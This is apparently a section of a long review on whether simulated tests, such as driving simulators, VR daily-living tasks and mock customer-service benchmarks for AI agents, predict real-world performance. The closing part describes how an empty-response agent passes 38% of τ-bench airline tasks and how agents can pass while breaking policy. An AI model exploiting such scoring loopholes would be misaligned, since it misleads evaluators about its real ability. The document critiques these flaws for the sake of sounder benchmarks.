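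Wynne and colleagues found no straightforward relationship between how realistic a simulator was and how valid its results were. The U.S. Department of Transportation does name insufficient realism as one possible reason why simulator results used in highway design fail to match road data.

Groeger and Murphy's experiment is a more direct test, because the same 30 people used the same driving software both in a real car surrounded by screens and at a desk with three monitors, a gaming steering wheel and pedals. Most measures barely differed between the two setups. At the desk, people reacted to brake lights somewhat faster (0.84 seconds against 0.96) and finished changing lanes sooner. Neither setup predicted how an examiner would rate the same people on the road, so using a real car added very little.

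Caffò and colleagues reviewed earlier reviews and found broad support for the validity of simulators. But they warn that evidence for one measure in one simulator does not show that other measures in that simulator are valid, or that the same measure is valid in a different simulator. For example, a clinic that buys a simulator because a published study validated its lane-keeping score still has no evidence that its braking score is valid.

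### A cannabis compound on the road and in the simulator

Drug effects on driving are often small, so detecting them is a demanding test for a simulator. Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues (2015) studied THC, the main active compound in cannabis, in *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*. On three separate days, 24 experienced drivers swallowed a capsule containing 10 mg of THC, 20 mg of THC or a placebo, without knowing which. Each time, they drove on a motorway for about an hour and then drove in a simulator.

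The main score was weaving. A device on the back of the car measured its distance from the left lane line four times a second, and the score was the standard deviation of those distances. For n distances x with mean x̄,

weaving = √[Σ(x − x̄)² / (n − 1)]

A driver who stays 30 cm from the centre of the lane scores close to zero, while one who spends equal time 20 cm to the left and 20 cm to the right of their usual line scores about 20 cm. In a second task, the driver followed a car that kept changing speed, and the researchers measured how long the driver took to adjust.

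| | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg | Rise from placebo to 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving on the road (cm) | 19.58 | 20.99 | 22.05 | 2.47 |
| Weaving in the simulator (cm) | 20.27 | 21.13 | 23.27 | 3.00 |
| Delay in following on the road (seconds) | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 0.45 |
| Delay in following in the simulator (seconds) | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 | 0.44 |

The weaving results are good evidence of relative validity. At the higher dose, weaving rose by a similar and clinically relevant amount in both settings. Jongen, Vermeeren and colleagues (2017) explain in *A pooled analysis of on-the-road highway driving studies in actual traffic* that researchers have treated rises of more than 2.4 cm as clinically relevant since they calibrated the road test with alcohol almost 30 years earlier.

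At the lower dose, 10 mg, the road test detected the drug (p = 0.02) and the simulator did not (p = 0.36). A company that had tested this dose only in the simulator might have reported no detectable effect on driving. The simulator probably missed the effect because its scores varied more between people. At 20 mg their spread was about one and a half times as wide as on the road, which makes a small average change harder to detect. The drug may also have been wearing off by the simulator test, because everyone drove on the road first. The concentration of THC in the blood halved between 1.5 and 4.25 hours after the 10 mg capsule, although Veldstra and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference. Chance could also easily account for the gap between the two rises at 10 mg (1.41 and 0.86 cm; p = 0.55).

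Veldstra and colleagues also claimed absolute validity for weaving. Average scores did not differ significantly between the simulator and the road, and the estimated effect of the setting was tiny. But with about 20 people, the real difference could still be a centimetre or two, which would matter when 2.4 cm counts as a relevant drug effect.

The researchers judged that car following in the simulator was not comparable with car following on the road. Drivers took longer to respond on the road, where their delay rose most at the lower dose, whereas in the simulator it rose steadily with dose. But the evidence that the drug acted differently in the two settings is weak. The rises at 20 mg were almost identical, a formal test found no reliable difference in the drug's effect (p = 0.40), and the reported statistics imply that only 11 drivers had complete data for both settings.

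The task also differed between the road and the simulator in ways unrelated to the simulator's quality. The lead car completed each change of speed in 50 seconds on the road and in 20 to 40 seconds in the simulator, and it travelled about 20 km/h faster on the road. On the road, other motorists sometimes pulled in between the two cars. If the results differ, it is therefore impossible to tell whether the simulator or the task caused the difference.

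### A night without sleep

Koopmans and colleagues ran a similar comparison using sleep deprivation instead of a drug. Twenty-four healthy men, aged 26 on average, drove on a motorway and in a simulator after a normal night's sleep and after a night awake. Weaving rose after the night awake, from 21.3 to 24.1 cm on the road and from 30.1 to 40.3 cm in the simulator.

The simulator lacks absolute validity here, because rested men weaved more in it than exhausted men did on a real motorway. The lost night of sleep also increased weaving more than three times as much in the simulator (10.0 cm against 2.8 cm), but the simulator's scores were noisier. In both settings the average increase was about six times its standard error, so the two were about equally sensitive to the lost night.

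Koopmans and colleagues also checked whether the men who weaved most in the simulator weaved most on the road. The correlation was 0.63 on the rested morning, 0.58 in the afternoon, and 0.31 after the night awake, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that sleep loss may affect simulated and real driving differently. That is possible, but the study, with 21 men, is too small to show that the agreement fell. The 95% confidence interval around 0.31 runs from about −0.14 to 0.65 and overlaps the interval around 0.63, which starts at about 0.30.

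### Older and younger drivers

Aksan, Hacker and colleagues (2016), in *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, compared two groups of drivers, with average ages of 35 and 77. In the simulator, 79 people completed up to four drives of 15 to 18 minutes each. 62 of them also drove a real car along an 18-mile route, and a driving instructor who had not seen their simulator results scored videos of the road drives for errors.

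| Measure | Did older drivers do worse? | Correlation between simulator and road |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | Yes, in both settings | 0.36 |
| Lane keeping | Yes, in both settings | 0.37 |
| Speed control | Yes, in both settings | 0.16 |
| Stopping | No clear difference in either setting | 0.13 |
| Turning | No clear difference in either setting | 0.22 |
| Overall performance | Yes, in both settings | 0.44 |

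The middle column shows that age differences appeared in the simulator on exactly the same measures as on the road. The correlations in the right-hand column give the simulator much weaker support. Only those for lane changes, lane keeping and overall performance were statistically significant, and the highest, 0.44, means that scores in the two settings shared about 19% of their variation. Leaving out one unusual driver raises that correlation to 0.52 and the shared variation to 27%.

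Even these correlations partly reflect age. Pooling two groups that differ both in the simulator and on the road raises the correlation, as pooling healthy and impaired people probably did in the virtual kitchen. For speed control, the reported averages and spreads imply that the age difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.13, compared with the observed 0.16. Among drivers of similar age, the simulator's speed score was therefore almost useless for identifying who controlled their speed well on the road. For lane changes, age accounts for about half of the correlation.

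Part of the problem is that scores with the same name measured different things. In the simulator, the speed score was the time a driver took to come within 5 mph of a new limit. On the road, the instructor counted how often the driver went more than 5 mph above or below the limit. A driver who adjusted promptly to a 50 mph limit and then crept up to 60 would do well in the simulator and badly on the road.

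### Drivers who feel sick

Aksan and colleagues excluded 28 of the 107 people who tried the simulator (26%) because they had symptoms of motion sickness on a trial drive, which left the 79 in the study. Older drivers were no more likely than younger ones to feel sick, so the exclusions probably did not distort the age comparison. In a clinic, however, a similar simulator would produce no usable result for about one person in four. Koopmans and colleagues also excluded anyone who showed signs of simulator sickness during screening.

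Sickness can also be hard to distinguish from the impairment a researcher wants to measure. In *A neuropsychological instrument measuring age-related cerebral decline in older drivers*, alcohol made people weave more in a simulator and feel sicker, with symptoms similar to drunkenness. The researchers could separate the two statistically because they had measured sickness and tested the same people sober. A clinician who sees a patient weave and look unwell in a single session has no such baseline for comparison.

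### Two simulators and an examiner

Groeger and Murphy tested 30 young drivers who had held a licence for at least a year. The drivers did seven tasks in each of two simulators, including following a car, taking bends, changing lanes on instruction and responding to a car that reversed out of a driveway. They also drove for about half an hour on real roads with a highly experienced examiner, who recorded faults by the rules of the Irish driving test. The researchers varied the order of the three drives.

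Overall scores in the two simulators correlated at 0.63 with each other, but at 0.05 (desktop) and 0.11 (full-sized) with the number of faults on the road. Eleven drivers committed at least one dangerous fault, an automatic fail, yet their simulator scores were no different from everyone else's. Another eight would have failed under the official rules for accumulating lesser faults, so about two thirds of these licensed drivers would have failed a driving test.

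A study of 30 people can't prove that the true correlation is zero. The confidence interval around 0.11 reaches about 0.45, which just includes the overall result of Aksan and colleagues. Their participants were also aged 25 to 87, and this wide range probably raised their correlation.

Another explanation is Groeger and Murphy's conclusion that driving consists of many largely separate skills. Within each simulator, people who were good at one task were seldom especially good at the others. On the road, different kinds of fault were only weakly related, and none of those relationships remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If driving skills are this separate, a score for braking and steering round obstacles can't substitute for an examiner's tally of mirror checks, signals and overtaking, however realistic the simulator. Scores from the two simulators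 agreed because the tasks and measurements were the same.

In some studies of older drivers, performance in a simulator was related to driving on the road. *Validation of a virtual driver assessment tool for older drivers* (2016) matched the simulator's route and scoring to those of the road test, and found that simulator errors predicted general driving safety. In *The validity of driving simulator to measure on-road driving performance*, Lee also found a significant positive association between overall simulator and on-road scores among 129 older drivers.

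Scoring both settings the same way does not always produce close agreement, however. Costello, Barco and colleagues (2024), in *Older adult driving performance assessed under simulated and on-road conditions*, used one system to record the errors of 61 drivers aged 66 to 92 in a simulator and on the road, and found only modest agreement between the two. A test of visual attention and a measure of basic cognition were related to both kinds of driving. Physical mobility and spatial reasoning were related only to simulator driving, while age and a paper test of visual search and speed were related only to road driving. Costello and colleagues consider simulators useful for research on the abilities behind driving, but not a clear substitute for a road test.

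### Why averages carry over better than individual scores

A simulator can reproduce the average effect of a drug or of age but rank individual drivers badly, because an average doesn't depend on which driver has which score. Suppose a pill adds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cm of weaving to five drivers on the road, and 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3 cm to the same drivers, in the same order, in a simulator. The average increase is 3 cm in both settings, so a researcher could measure the pill's average effect in either. But the correlation between the two sets of increases is −0.3, and a doctor who used the simulator to find the most affected driver would pick the third instead of the fifth.

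Random variation causes much of this. It largely cancels out in an average, whose standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people:

standard error of the average = standard deviation / √n

In Koopmans and colleagues' rested drives, a man's simulator score in the afternoon could easily be anywhere from 7 cm lower to 11 cm higher than in the morning. These changes had a standard deviation of about 4.6 cm, so the average change for 24 men has a standard error of 4.6 / √24, or about 0.9 cm. A 10 cm rise in the group average after a sleepless night is therefore too large to be ordinary variation, but one man's score might rise that much between morning and afternoon without any loss of sleep.

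Measured in centimetres, changes in weaving varied less in the road test than in the simulator, ranging from 2.6 cm lower to 4.3 cm higher. But weaving on the road rose by an average of only 2.8 cm after the sleepless night, so the road test could not reliably identify an individual tired man from his weaving either.

Noise of this size also limits how strongly individual drivers' results in the simulator and on the road can correlate. The same rested drives give a reliability of about 0.62 in the simulator and 0.72 on the road, so the highest correlation to expect between them is about √(0.62 × 0.72), or 0.67. The observed correlations of 0.63 and 0.58 are close to that limit. Repeating the drives and averaging the results might well improve the agreement when both settings measure the same thing, as they did here with weaving. It would do little to improve agreement for Groeger and Murphy's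 drivers if the simulator and the examiner were assessing different skills.

People also differ in ways that affect their driving in only one setting. In the simulator, some feel queasy, some have played driving games for years, and some misjudge the distance to a car on a flat screen. On the road, some drive more carefully because an instructor is sitting beside them. These influences may barely change the measured difference between a drug and a placebo, since they affect the same person in both sessions. But they still affect each person's score, and a clinician cannot subtract them.

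### Patients with brain injury, stroke or Parkinson's disease

Researchers have published more than a hundred articles on simulators as a diagnostic tool for people with neurological conditions, but only about 20 included a road test. *Methods to evaluate driving competence for people with acquired brain injury (ABI)* (2023), a review of the more rigorous evidence, found only one study of the validity of simulators after stroke, which was of low quality, and advises caution.

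An early comparison by Nouri and Tinson in 1988, which *Screening Fitness to Drive After Stroke Across Demographic Subgroups* (2025) summarises, rated 38 stroke patients as pass, borderline or fail in a simulator and on the road. Agreement between the ratings had a kappa of 0.29. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would make the two ratings match for 40% of patients, a kappa of 0.29 means that they matched for about 57%. Simulators have improved a great deal since 1988, but greater realism doesn't always make a simulator more valid, so a clinic can't assume that a newer model would do better.

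Simulators have shown more encouraging results when added to other tests. Devos and colleagues used four clinical measures, including disease duration and sensitivity to visual contrast, to predict whether people with Parkinson's disease would pass a road test. The measures classified 90% of patients correctly, and adding a simulator score raised this to 97.5%. All of the improvement came from safe drivers whom the clinical measures had wrongly flagged, while the share of unsafe drivers detected stayed at 91%. After traumatic brain injury, adding a simulator to a test of visual attention raised the share of unfit drivers detected from 78% to 87%. In stroke patients, however, paper tests of mental speed and divided attention have generally predicted road-test results better than simulators have.

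Simulators may be more useful for practice. *Predictors of Return to Driving in Patients With Acquired Brain Injury* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that training in a simulator made patients about 3.4 times as likely to pass a road test. This is again an average effect, and training can help patients as a group even if simulator scores are not accurate for individual patients.

### What a score can tell a clinician about one driver

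The figures from Aksan and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Their drivers made about 22 errors on the road on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. Someone about whom nothing else is known would therefore be expected to make between about 4 and 39 errors, assuming that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Now suppose that this person's overall simulator score is one standard deviation worse than average. With a correlation of 0.44, the best estimate rises to 22 + 0.44 × 9, or about 26 errors. The standard deviation around that estimate is

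9 × √(1 − 0.44²) ≈ 8

so the likely range is still about 10 to 42. The simulator has moved the estimate in the right direction but narrowed the range by only about a tenth. With Groeger and Murphy's correlations it would hardly have changed anything.

A clinician can reasonably treat poor driving in a simulator as a reason to investigate further, particularly if it fits the patient's other test results and the patient did not feel sick during the drive. Specific failures may be more informative than the total score. For example, a patient who repeatedly fails to notice pedestrians on the left may have a visual problem that half an hour on quiet roads would not reveal. But a simulator score alone is not enough to justify taking away a licence or to show that a patient is safe to drive.

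The road test also has weaknesses. Sawada, Sakaue and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminant Validity of the Standardized On-Road Assessment for Drivers (SOAD)*, note that researchers treat it as the gold standard although its reliability and validity are not well established. The examiner watches the patient drive one route on one day, usually in daylight, and has a second set of brakes within reach. When the simulator result differs from the examiner's judgement, the examiner may be wrong. But the road test uses a real car in real traffic, so a clinician who has to choose between them has better grounds for trusting the road test.

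## Studies that follow people into later daily life

A half-hour road test with an examiner covers only a small sample of a person's driving, and the months that follow provide a much larger one. If a virtual test can forecast everyday functioning, people who do badly on it should later crash more often, forget their medicines more often or need more help at home. To check this, researchers have to test people and then follow them over time.

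Predicting who will later have trouble in daily life is also harder for a virtual test than telling diagnosed patients from healthy people, because the people being compared seem to be in much the same condition.

### Why few researchers wait

Serious events are rare, so studies of them have to be large and expensive. Suppose 5% of drivers with good simulator scores crash within a few years, and 10% of those with poor scores. A study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Most of the studies of virtual tests described so far had fewer than 100 participants in total.

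People also drop out of these studies, usually not at random. Someone who has moved into a care home or given up driving is hard to follow, but may be the person the test should have identified.

People who stay in a study differ in how often they face the risk being measured. A man who drives to the shops once a week has fewer chances to crash than a woman who commutes on a motorway, even if she is the better driver. The test can also change the outcome. If a patient stops driving because a doctor saw a poor score, the crash that the score might have predicted won't happen.

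Test developers often leave follow-up studies for later. *Validation of a computerized driving simulator test of cognitive abilities*, for example, lists whether the test predicts crash risk as a question for future studies.

### Eleven drivers after a brain injury

Lew and colleagues (2005) followed 11 patients with moderate to severe traumatic brain injury. At the start, each patient drove in a simulator for 30 minutes. The software combined 12 measures into a Simulator Performance Index, and a trained observer rated the simulated drive using the Driving Performance Inventory. A certified evaluator also tested the patients on the road. Sixteen healthy people used the simulator to provide normal scores for comparison.

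Ten months later, family members watched the patients drive for at least three hours over four weeks and filled in the same inventory.

In the simulator, the patients controlled their speed and steering worse than the healthy group, had more accidents and did worse on a divided-attention task. Their index scores predicted how relatives later rated the patients' handling of the controls, regulation of speed and direction, and judgement and self-control. The link with real accidents was only a trend. The automated index also predicted later driving better than the observer's ratings did, even though the observer used the same form as the relatives, which should have helped the observer.

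The researchers were surprised to find no significant relation between the road test results and later driving. They concluded that a simulator may sometimes be a more sensitive predictor of long-term driving than a road test.

Eleven people are too few to establish that. In a sample of this size, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant. If the road test's true correlation with later driving were 0.5, which would be a good result in this field, the result would fall short of significance about two times in three. If the simulator had correlated at 0.70 with a relative's rating and the road test at 0.40, only the first would be significant, yet a gap of that size could easily be chance. The simulator's significant correlations may also be too high, because a true correlation of 0.4 could reach significance only if the study overestimated it.

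The road test may also have had less chance to predict relatives' ratings, because relatives could rate only patients who were driving. If a bad road test had kept some patients off the road, the remaining patients' results would have been too similar to predict much.

The road test had no staged hazards, but that can explain only part of its apparent failure, because three hours of ordinary driving with a relative probably include few emergencies too.

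Family ratings can also be incomplete or biased. A passenger may notice late braking but miss an unchecked mirror, and doesn't see the drives the patient makes alone or late at night. The patient may also drive more carefully with a relative in the car. A wife who depends on her husband for lifts may rate him leniently, while a mother who remembers the accident may be too critical. Relatives who know the patient's earlier test results may rate the driving as those results lead them to expect.

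Lew and colleagues compared the simulator with a road test and an observer, so their results don't show whether it improves on cheaper paper tests. The wider literature does little to settle that question. Ortoleva (2012), in *Prediction of Driving Capacity*, reviewed studies of 37 possible predictors of driving after brain injury. Nineteen showed no association with driving. Of the remaining 18, ten had been examined in only one study, and results for the other eight were contradictory except for the time between the injury and the driving evaluation. *Evidence Based Review of Fitness-to-Drive and Return-to-Driving Following Traumatic Brain Injury* covers 24 studies and identifies only one probable predictor from the road studies, the duration of the patient's confusion and memory loss after the injury, which a clinician may be able to get from the hospital notes.

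### Simulator scores and later crashes

Crash records don't rely on a relative's opinion, but they are incomplete. Drivers sometimes agree not to report a collision, and one state may not learn of a crash in another. Drivers' own accounts depend on memory and honesty.

Hoffman and McDowd (2010), in *Simulator driving performance predicts accident reports five years later*, followed 114 older adults who had driven a fairly basic simulator. Over the next five years, those who had done badly in it were significantly more likely to have an accident that was at least partly their fault. This is better evidence than Lew and colleagues had, because the sample was ten times as large and the outcome was an accident instead of a rating. Cox, Taylor and Kovatchev (1999), in *Driving simulator performance predicts future accidents among older drivers*, had already reported a similar link in a two-page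 article.

This result calls for caution for two reasons. The same simulator scores showed no relation to the accidents drivers reported for the three years before the test. A test might predict future accidents better than past ones, since abilities decline and some people drive more carefully after a crash, but one success after one failure could also be luck. The study also lost a quarter of its participants, who may have included many of the worst drivers.

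The participants had also taken two tests of vision and attention, the Useful Field of View test and DriverScan. Hoffman and McDowd identify the simulator, not these tests, as the predictor of at-fault accidents. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the simulator compares with the paper tests clinics normally use.

Traffic violations are more common than crashes, so smaller studies can use them as an outcome. Researchers compared the simulator performance of 129 older drivers with their penalty points over three years, adjusting for age, gender and weekly hours of driving. Performance on tasks that tested working memory and use of the indicator was related to the number of violations. However, part of the three-year record seems to predate the simulator drive, so the study was not purely predictive.

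*Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (Walshe et al., 2023), by far the largest study, linked the virtual drives of 16,914 new drivers under 25 in Ohio to later police crash reports. Each person had done the virtual drive at the licensing office and passed the road test the same day. Software sorted them into classes by how they drove in the virtual test. Crash risk was 10% below average in the best class and 11% above average in the class with major problems and dangerous behaviour.

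The difference between these classes is small, though with so many drivers it is unlikely to be due to chance. The worst class had a risk about 23% higher than the best (1.11 divided by 0.90). If 10 in every 100 new drivers crashed in their first year, roughly 9 in 100 of the best class and 11 in 100 of the worst would crash. This might help an insurer or a state decide who gets extra lessons, but a parent would learn very little from it about one teenager.

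Drivers' age when they got their licence predicted crashes about as well as the virtual drive did. Those licensed at 18 had a crash risk 16% above average. The virtual drive added some information beyond age, because its results still predicted crashes after adjustment for age, sex and neighbourhood wealth. Walshe and colleagues did not compare the virtual drive with a written test.

The study probably understates what the virtual drive can do, because it excluded everyone who failed the road test. It also could not account for how much each person drove. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where several of the researchers work, discloses that co-author Flaura Winston is an inventor of the virtual test and owns part of the company that runs it.

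### A fire drill as a test for dementia

Tarnanas, Schlee and colleagues (2013), in *Ecological Validity of Virtual Reality Daily Living Activities Screening for Early Dementia*, followed older people in Thessaloniki, Greece, for three years. In the virtual task, participants tried to escape a fire by getting from the second floor of a block of flats to the ground. This involved steps such as finding out how big the fire was and avoiding the smoke. Cameras and motion sensors tracked their bodies and hands. The task included six fires of increasing difficulty.

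The score started as the share of the session the person spent on the required activities, so someone who spent 240 of 400 seconds on them would start at 0.6. The software then adjusted the score for steps the person left out, repeated, did in the wrong order or needed several attempts to complete.

Of the 232 people who enrolled, 205 completed the yearly assessments: 72 healthy people, 65 with mild cognitive impairment that affected only memory, and 68 with mild Alzheimer's disease. The fire drill separated the groups well. The figures below give the probability that a randomly chosen person from the healthier group scores better than one from the more impaired group, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

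| Test | Healthy or mildly impaired | Mildly impaired or mild Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual fire drill | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Delayed recall of a word list | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Mini-Mental State Examination, a short cognitive test | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Bristol scale of daily activities | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Blessed scale of daily activities | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The fire drill was clearly better than the inexpensive tests at detecting mild impairment, but not at distinguishing it from Alzheimer's disease. These figures show how well each test separated groups that doctors had already diagnosed, not how well it predicted what happened to people later.

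Tarnanas and colleagues studied what predicted whether people with mild impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. The best predictor was how fast a person's fire drill score changed, with an odds ratio of 2.8 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 6.0). Their model classified 88% of people correctly.

That figure should be compared with the accuracy of predicting that no patient will develop Alzheimer's disease. Tarnanas and colleagues cite evidence that 10% to 15% of such patients develop it each year, which comes to between 27% and 39% over three years, so that prediction would be right for 61% to 73% of patients. They do not report how many people actually developed the disease.

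A more serious problem is that the rate of change was measured over the same three years in which people developed the disease. A falling score may accompany the illness rather than predict it, and a doctor seeing a patient for the first time has no rate of change to use.

The fire drill also barely improved on a questionnaire, the Bristol scale. On a measure of how well each model fitted the data, from 0 to 1, the fire drill scored 0.564 and the Bristol scale 0.563. The fire drill had a higher odds ratio (2.8 against 1.9), but odds ratios depend on the units of each scale. *Newly emerging IADL impairment predicts subsequent cognitive decline*, which draws on four large groups of older people, also found that new difficulty with everyday tasks, which costs almost nothing to ask about, was an early sign of later decline.

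In an analysis they called exploratory, Tarnanas and colleagues also report that a cut-off of 20 on the fire drill predicted Alzheimer's disease with 100% sensitivity and 94% specificity. But a cut-off of 20 had already separated healthy people from mildly impaired ones almost perfectly. If both figures refer to the same score, nearly all the mildly impaired people scored in the impaired range, so the cut-off could not also be used to predict which of them would get worse. The numbers of men and women in the three groups add up to 62, 70 and 73, not the reported 72, 65 and 68, which is another reason to wait for a replication.

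*Five-year biomarker progression variability for Alzheimer's disease dementia prediction* (2015) followed 215 people for longer and combined changes in a measure of complex daily activities with changes in brain scans. The combined changes were associated with later decline, even in people who were healthy at the start. Because the published risk estimates combine the two, they don't show how much the daily-activity measure contributed. *VR-based path integration predicts individual risk of rapid cortical decline* found that a virtual navigation task predicted thinning of the brain's outer layer over a year. This may matter for early diagnosis, but it doesn't show that anyone had trouble with daily activities.

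### Virtual errands and later independence

The Virtual Reality Functional Capacity Assessment Tool (VRFCAT) is a tablet-based test of simulated errands. The person checks a recipe, makes a shopping list, catches the right bus, buys the food and pays the fare home. The main score is the total time taken to complete 12 such objectives, each with a limit of 300 seconds.

In *Utility of two computerized assessments for predicting clinical progression*, Schoemaker, Atkins and colleagues (2025) gave a short version to 51 people with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease, along with an ordinary computerised battery of cognitive tests. About nine and a half months later, clinicians rated them again on the Clinical Dementia Rating, which covers home life and personal care as well as memory and thinking. Eighteen people had worsened by at least half a point, the smallest step on the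 scale.

Unlike the fire drill analysis, this one predicted later decline from a single early score. Scores on the virtual errands explained 16% of the variation in decline, and scores on the ordinary battery explained 24%. With 51 people, the gap could be due to chance, but the virtual test showed no advantage. In people with schizophrenia, the VRFCAT correlates at about 0.65 with a similar battery. If the correlation were the same here, then by the formula for combining two tests, they would together explain about 25% of the variation, one percentage point more than the battery alone.

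Evidence on later independence or work is missing for people with schizophrenia. *Content Validity and Psychometric Properties Assessment* (Klein, Horan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the VRFCAT and analyses data from about 1,800 patients in three drug trials, but it presents no study that checked whether low scorers later lost a job or had to move into supported housing. Researchers use simulated errands in trials partly because changes in real life may take longer to appear than a trial lasts. For the same reason, a trial may end before anyone can check whether the scores predicted those changes.

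In the same-day results, VRFCAT scores correlated at 0.65 with the cognitive battery, but at only 0.26 with an interviewer's rating of the patient's cognitive difficulties and 0.09 with the patient's own report. Klein and colleagues suggest that the different methods of measurement explain much of the drop, and that some patients misjudge their own abilities. Both are likely. Even so, calling the test "functional" is not yet justified when it agrees so much better with other tests than with accounts of the patient's difficulties.

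The trials could provide a first check at little extra cost. Patients took the VRFCAT at the start and interviewers rated them 26 weeks later, but the published correlations pair only scores from the same visit. Researchers could use data from the placebo patients to test whether the first VRFCAT score predicts the last interview rating, and whether it still does after accounting for scores on the cognitive battery.

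## Mock environments for AI agents tested against real users and devices

AI agents are easier to retest than patients, who remember some of their errands from the first attempt. A developer can run the same agent on the same task many times without fatigue or practice affecting the results. To check whether simulated customers are realistic, researchers can replace them with people and keep the same agent, much as the kitchen studies had the same person make breakfast on a screen and with real objects. Two groups did this in 2026, both with a mock customer-service desk called τ-bench ("tau-bench").

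### How τ-bench works

In τ-bench, the agent serves customers of an online shop or an airline. As Yao, Shinn and colleagues explain in *τ-bench* (2025), every task has the same four parts:

- A user simulator, which is a language model with private instructions about who the customer is and what the customer wants.
- A database of customers, orders and products, or of flights and reservations.
- Tools with which the agent can look up records in the database or change them.
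- A written policy that the agent must follow, such as a rule that basic economy tickets cannot be changed.

The simulated customer opens with a request. The agent can then send messages or use tools, and the customer sees only the messages. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the final database with the expected one.

In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Her instructions add that she is in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle, with the refund going to the right credit card, and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is a product of two checks, each worth 0 or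 1:

score = (database matches) × (required information given)

Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that each task has only one correct outcome, and rewrote any that proved ambiguous in trial runs. The conversation can reach that outcome by many routes, and the program scores them all the same. This makes scoring fast and consistent, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass while breaking the policy, for example by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it.

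A single wrong change to the database usually makes an agent fail the task. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that each additional deviation in an action that changes the database cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an agent's chance of success from 75% to about 19%.

A company also needs an agent that succeeds every time. If an agent passes c of n runs of a task, the estimated chance that it would pass k runs in a row is

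C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that passes six of eight runs has a 75% chance of passing once and a (6 × 5) / (8 × 7), or 54%, chance of passing twice in a row. On the retail tasks, the model GPT-4o passed about 61% of single runs, but its average chance of passing eight in a row was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

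### Websites, desktops and command lines

Other mock environments consist of artificial websites, business software or whole computer desktops, and the agent works through the screen or a command line. The best agents now do well in many of them. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of errors in long desktop tasks, three agents running on commercial models completed 66.9% to 85.0% of the tasks within three tries. Open-source agents completed 5.1% to 18.1%. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which uses real business web applications, agents scored lowest on long tasks that involved several applications and many detailed checks. They often never reached the required operation.

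Agents also now score near the top on the customer-service tasks. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page marks a later version of τ-bench as saturated, meaning that good agents' scores are too close to tell them apart. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since added banking tasks in which the agent has to search 698 internal documents. *τ³-Bench*, Sierra's announcement of the addition, reports that the best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed about a quarter of the banking tasks, and only 40% even when given the right documents.

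### The agent that did nothing

A high score can also come from a faulty task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested τ-bench with an agent that returned only empty responses. That agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), compared with 35% for an agent running on GPT-4o.

The empty agent passed because some customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. The empty agent has never read the policy, but it also leaves the database unchanged, so the program cannot distinguish a correct refusal from no response.

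To fix this, a developer could report the impossible tasks separately or require the agent to explain its refusal. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would not solve the problem, because a working agent can fail an impossible task by giving in to the customer. Its score therefore doesn't show how many of its passes came from tasks that a silent agent would also pass.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a sound test. First, an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The airline tasks failed this condition. Second, the scoring program passes an agent if and only if it completed the task. WebArena, a set of mock websites, failed this condition because its text matching accepted some wrong answers, which inflated scores by 5.2%. Zhu and colleagues examined ten sets of agent tests and found that seven violated the first condition and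 seven violated the second.

Researchers have since found other faults in the airline tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original version, 24 of the 50 have known problems. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, some require a cancellation that the policy forbids, and some tasks refer to dates that have already passed. Princeton now bases its main results on the other 26 tasks, on which the best agent scores 83.1%.

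Sierra corrected the airline, retail and telecom tasks in the τ³-Bench release, which Victor Barres, a developer of the second version, dates to 18 March 2026. It drew on outside audits, particularly by people at Amazon. Sierra says it fixed wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks and tightened the scoring, but it does not say in its announcement whether an empty agent still passes. Users of the new version could check by running one.

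Repairing a benchmark can change agents' scores a lot but barely affect their ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work at a command line. In one task, according to Terminal-Bench (2026), the instructions specified one database language but the tests required another. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). The faulty version therefore had good relative validity but poor absolute validity. The good relative validity was partly luck, since the faults affected most agents alike. Tasks that reward an agent for not responding would favour one that gives up easily, which could change the ranking.

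### 451 people in place of the simulator

Correcting the answer key does not fix problems with the simulated customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 of the original τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, producing 495 conversations. They also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout the main comparison.

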